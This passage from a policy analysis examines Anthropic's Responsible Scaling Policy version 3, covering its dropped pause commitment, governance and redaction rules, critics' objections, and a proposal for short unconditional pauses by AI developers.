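Anthropic had also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened that argument. A company might also be unable to meet some of the higher requirements alone. The research organization RAND calls its highest security level, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its higher safety levels easy to meet by defining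 them loosely, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious objection to any threshold when the company that has to pay for the response also decides whether a model has crossed it.

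Under version 3, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a risk report is good enough. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already creating much of the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also have to approve it. (The trust is a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's board.) Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern models that have reached its automated research threshold:

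- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then has to make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It then has to match their overall level of protection.

Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic expects a pause to do the most harm in that situation, where the temptation to cut corners is also strong. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

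Anthropic had revised version 3 four times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports, as it had already done in its previous report. It also stopped promising to show the unredacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance, and instead promised to show it to at least 200 employees.

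The biggest change is in what happens when the argument for safety is weak. Under the 2025 rule, failing to show that a model was below a threshold led to stronger safeguards. When METR found in October 2026 that Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, the policy didn't require Anthropic to stop or change anything. METR did agree that the risk was low, so a pause might not have been justified. But if METR had disagreed, the policy would still have left any response to Anthropic's leaders or board.

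### How good the reasons for the change were

In their assessment for GovAI, Williams and Freund moved from a rather negative view to a more positive one. They found that Anthropic had kept all of its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. They also valued the new reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. No other leading company did this in a structured way. On balance, they thought it better to be honest about the limits than to keep promises that the company wouldn't follow in practice.

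They also pointed out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. The next version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to be binding.

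Williams and Freund still thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise would have attracted public criticism and perhaps regulators, while a report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead will probably get less attention. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also criticized Anthropic for setting its own goals, judging its own progress and choosing its own redactions.

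Other critics doubt the company's motives. After Anthropic called in June 2026 for a worldwide way to slow AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said it wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair Max Tegmark criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself. These criticisms can't settle whether the competition argument is correct, but they show a drawback of the change, which is that a promise with many conditions requires more trust in the company that makes it.

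Anthropic's experience is some of the best evidence for firm requirements. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to develop the filters it needed for ASL-3. In version 3 of the policy, it tries to get the same effect from a public roadmap of goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. This can work for research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months before the deadline. But a goal of this kind doesn't compete with a product launch, so meeting it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a valuable model.

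### Whether a developer should promise to pause alone

The competition argument depends on how stopping changes the risk from other developers. Suppose a careful developer's next run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless competitor's has a 3% chance. If the careful developer stops, its 1% is removed, so the world is worse off only if the competitor's risk rises above 4%. This could happen if the careful developer's safety research would have made the competitor's model safer, or if the careful developer lost influence over regulation by falling behind. The competitor's risk could also fall, since a company with less competition has less reason to rush.

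Nobody has good estimates of these effects, and every leading developer can claim to be the careful one, so all of them could justify continuing on the grounds that the others are worse. Outsiders should ask for much stronger evidence when a company uses this argument to justify its own run than when it uses it to call for regulation. Williams and Freund accept that the competition problem is real but think that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be pushing harder for strong rules.

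The competition argument is weak against short pauses and much stronger against long ones. A developer that pauses for six weeks loses a tenth of an order of magnitude, which is unlikely to change who leads the industry, but the loss from a six-month pause could.

OpenAI recently stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back a large run for longer, without waiting for competitors to do the same. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Axios also reported a training delay, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases. Delaying pretraining gives a company time to improve containment before the new model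 exists, whereas delaying a release leaves an existing model's weights exposed to theft.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day of trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short delay doesn't necessarily lower a company's share price.

These pauses also show that a company may stop without a binding promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary. Amodei wants developers to slow down but still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A voluntary pause depends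 on such beliefs, so it may not happen when the company's leaders are confident and wrong.

Long pauses probably need an agreement between developers. In June 2026 Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to others, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It wanted several well-resourced developers to agree on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued the same week that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules. But an agreement would be hard to enforce. Anthropic pointed out, in a passage quoted by Quartz (2026), that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

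A developer could make a useful promise without waiting for such an agreement. It could commit unconditionally to pause for a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, whenever it can't show an adequate margin, and to publish the reason. If it still couldn't show one after the pause, it would need approval from its board and an assessment by outside reviewers before continuing. The promise would be easy enough to keep in a close race, and breaking it would be obvious. The developer might not fix the problem in six weeks, but it could no longer use competition as a reason to skip the pause. Anthropic could include such a commitment in the framework on the pace of AI development that it plans to publish by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).
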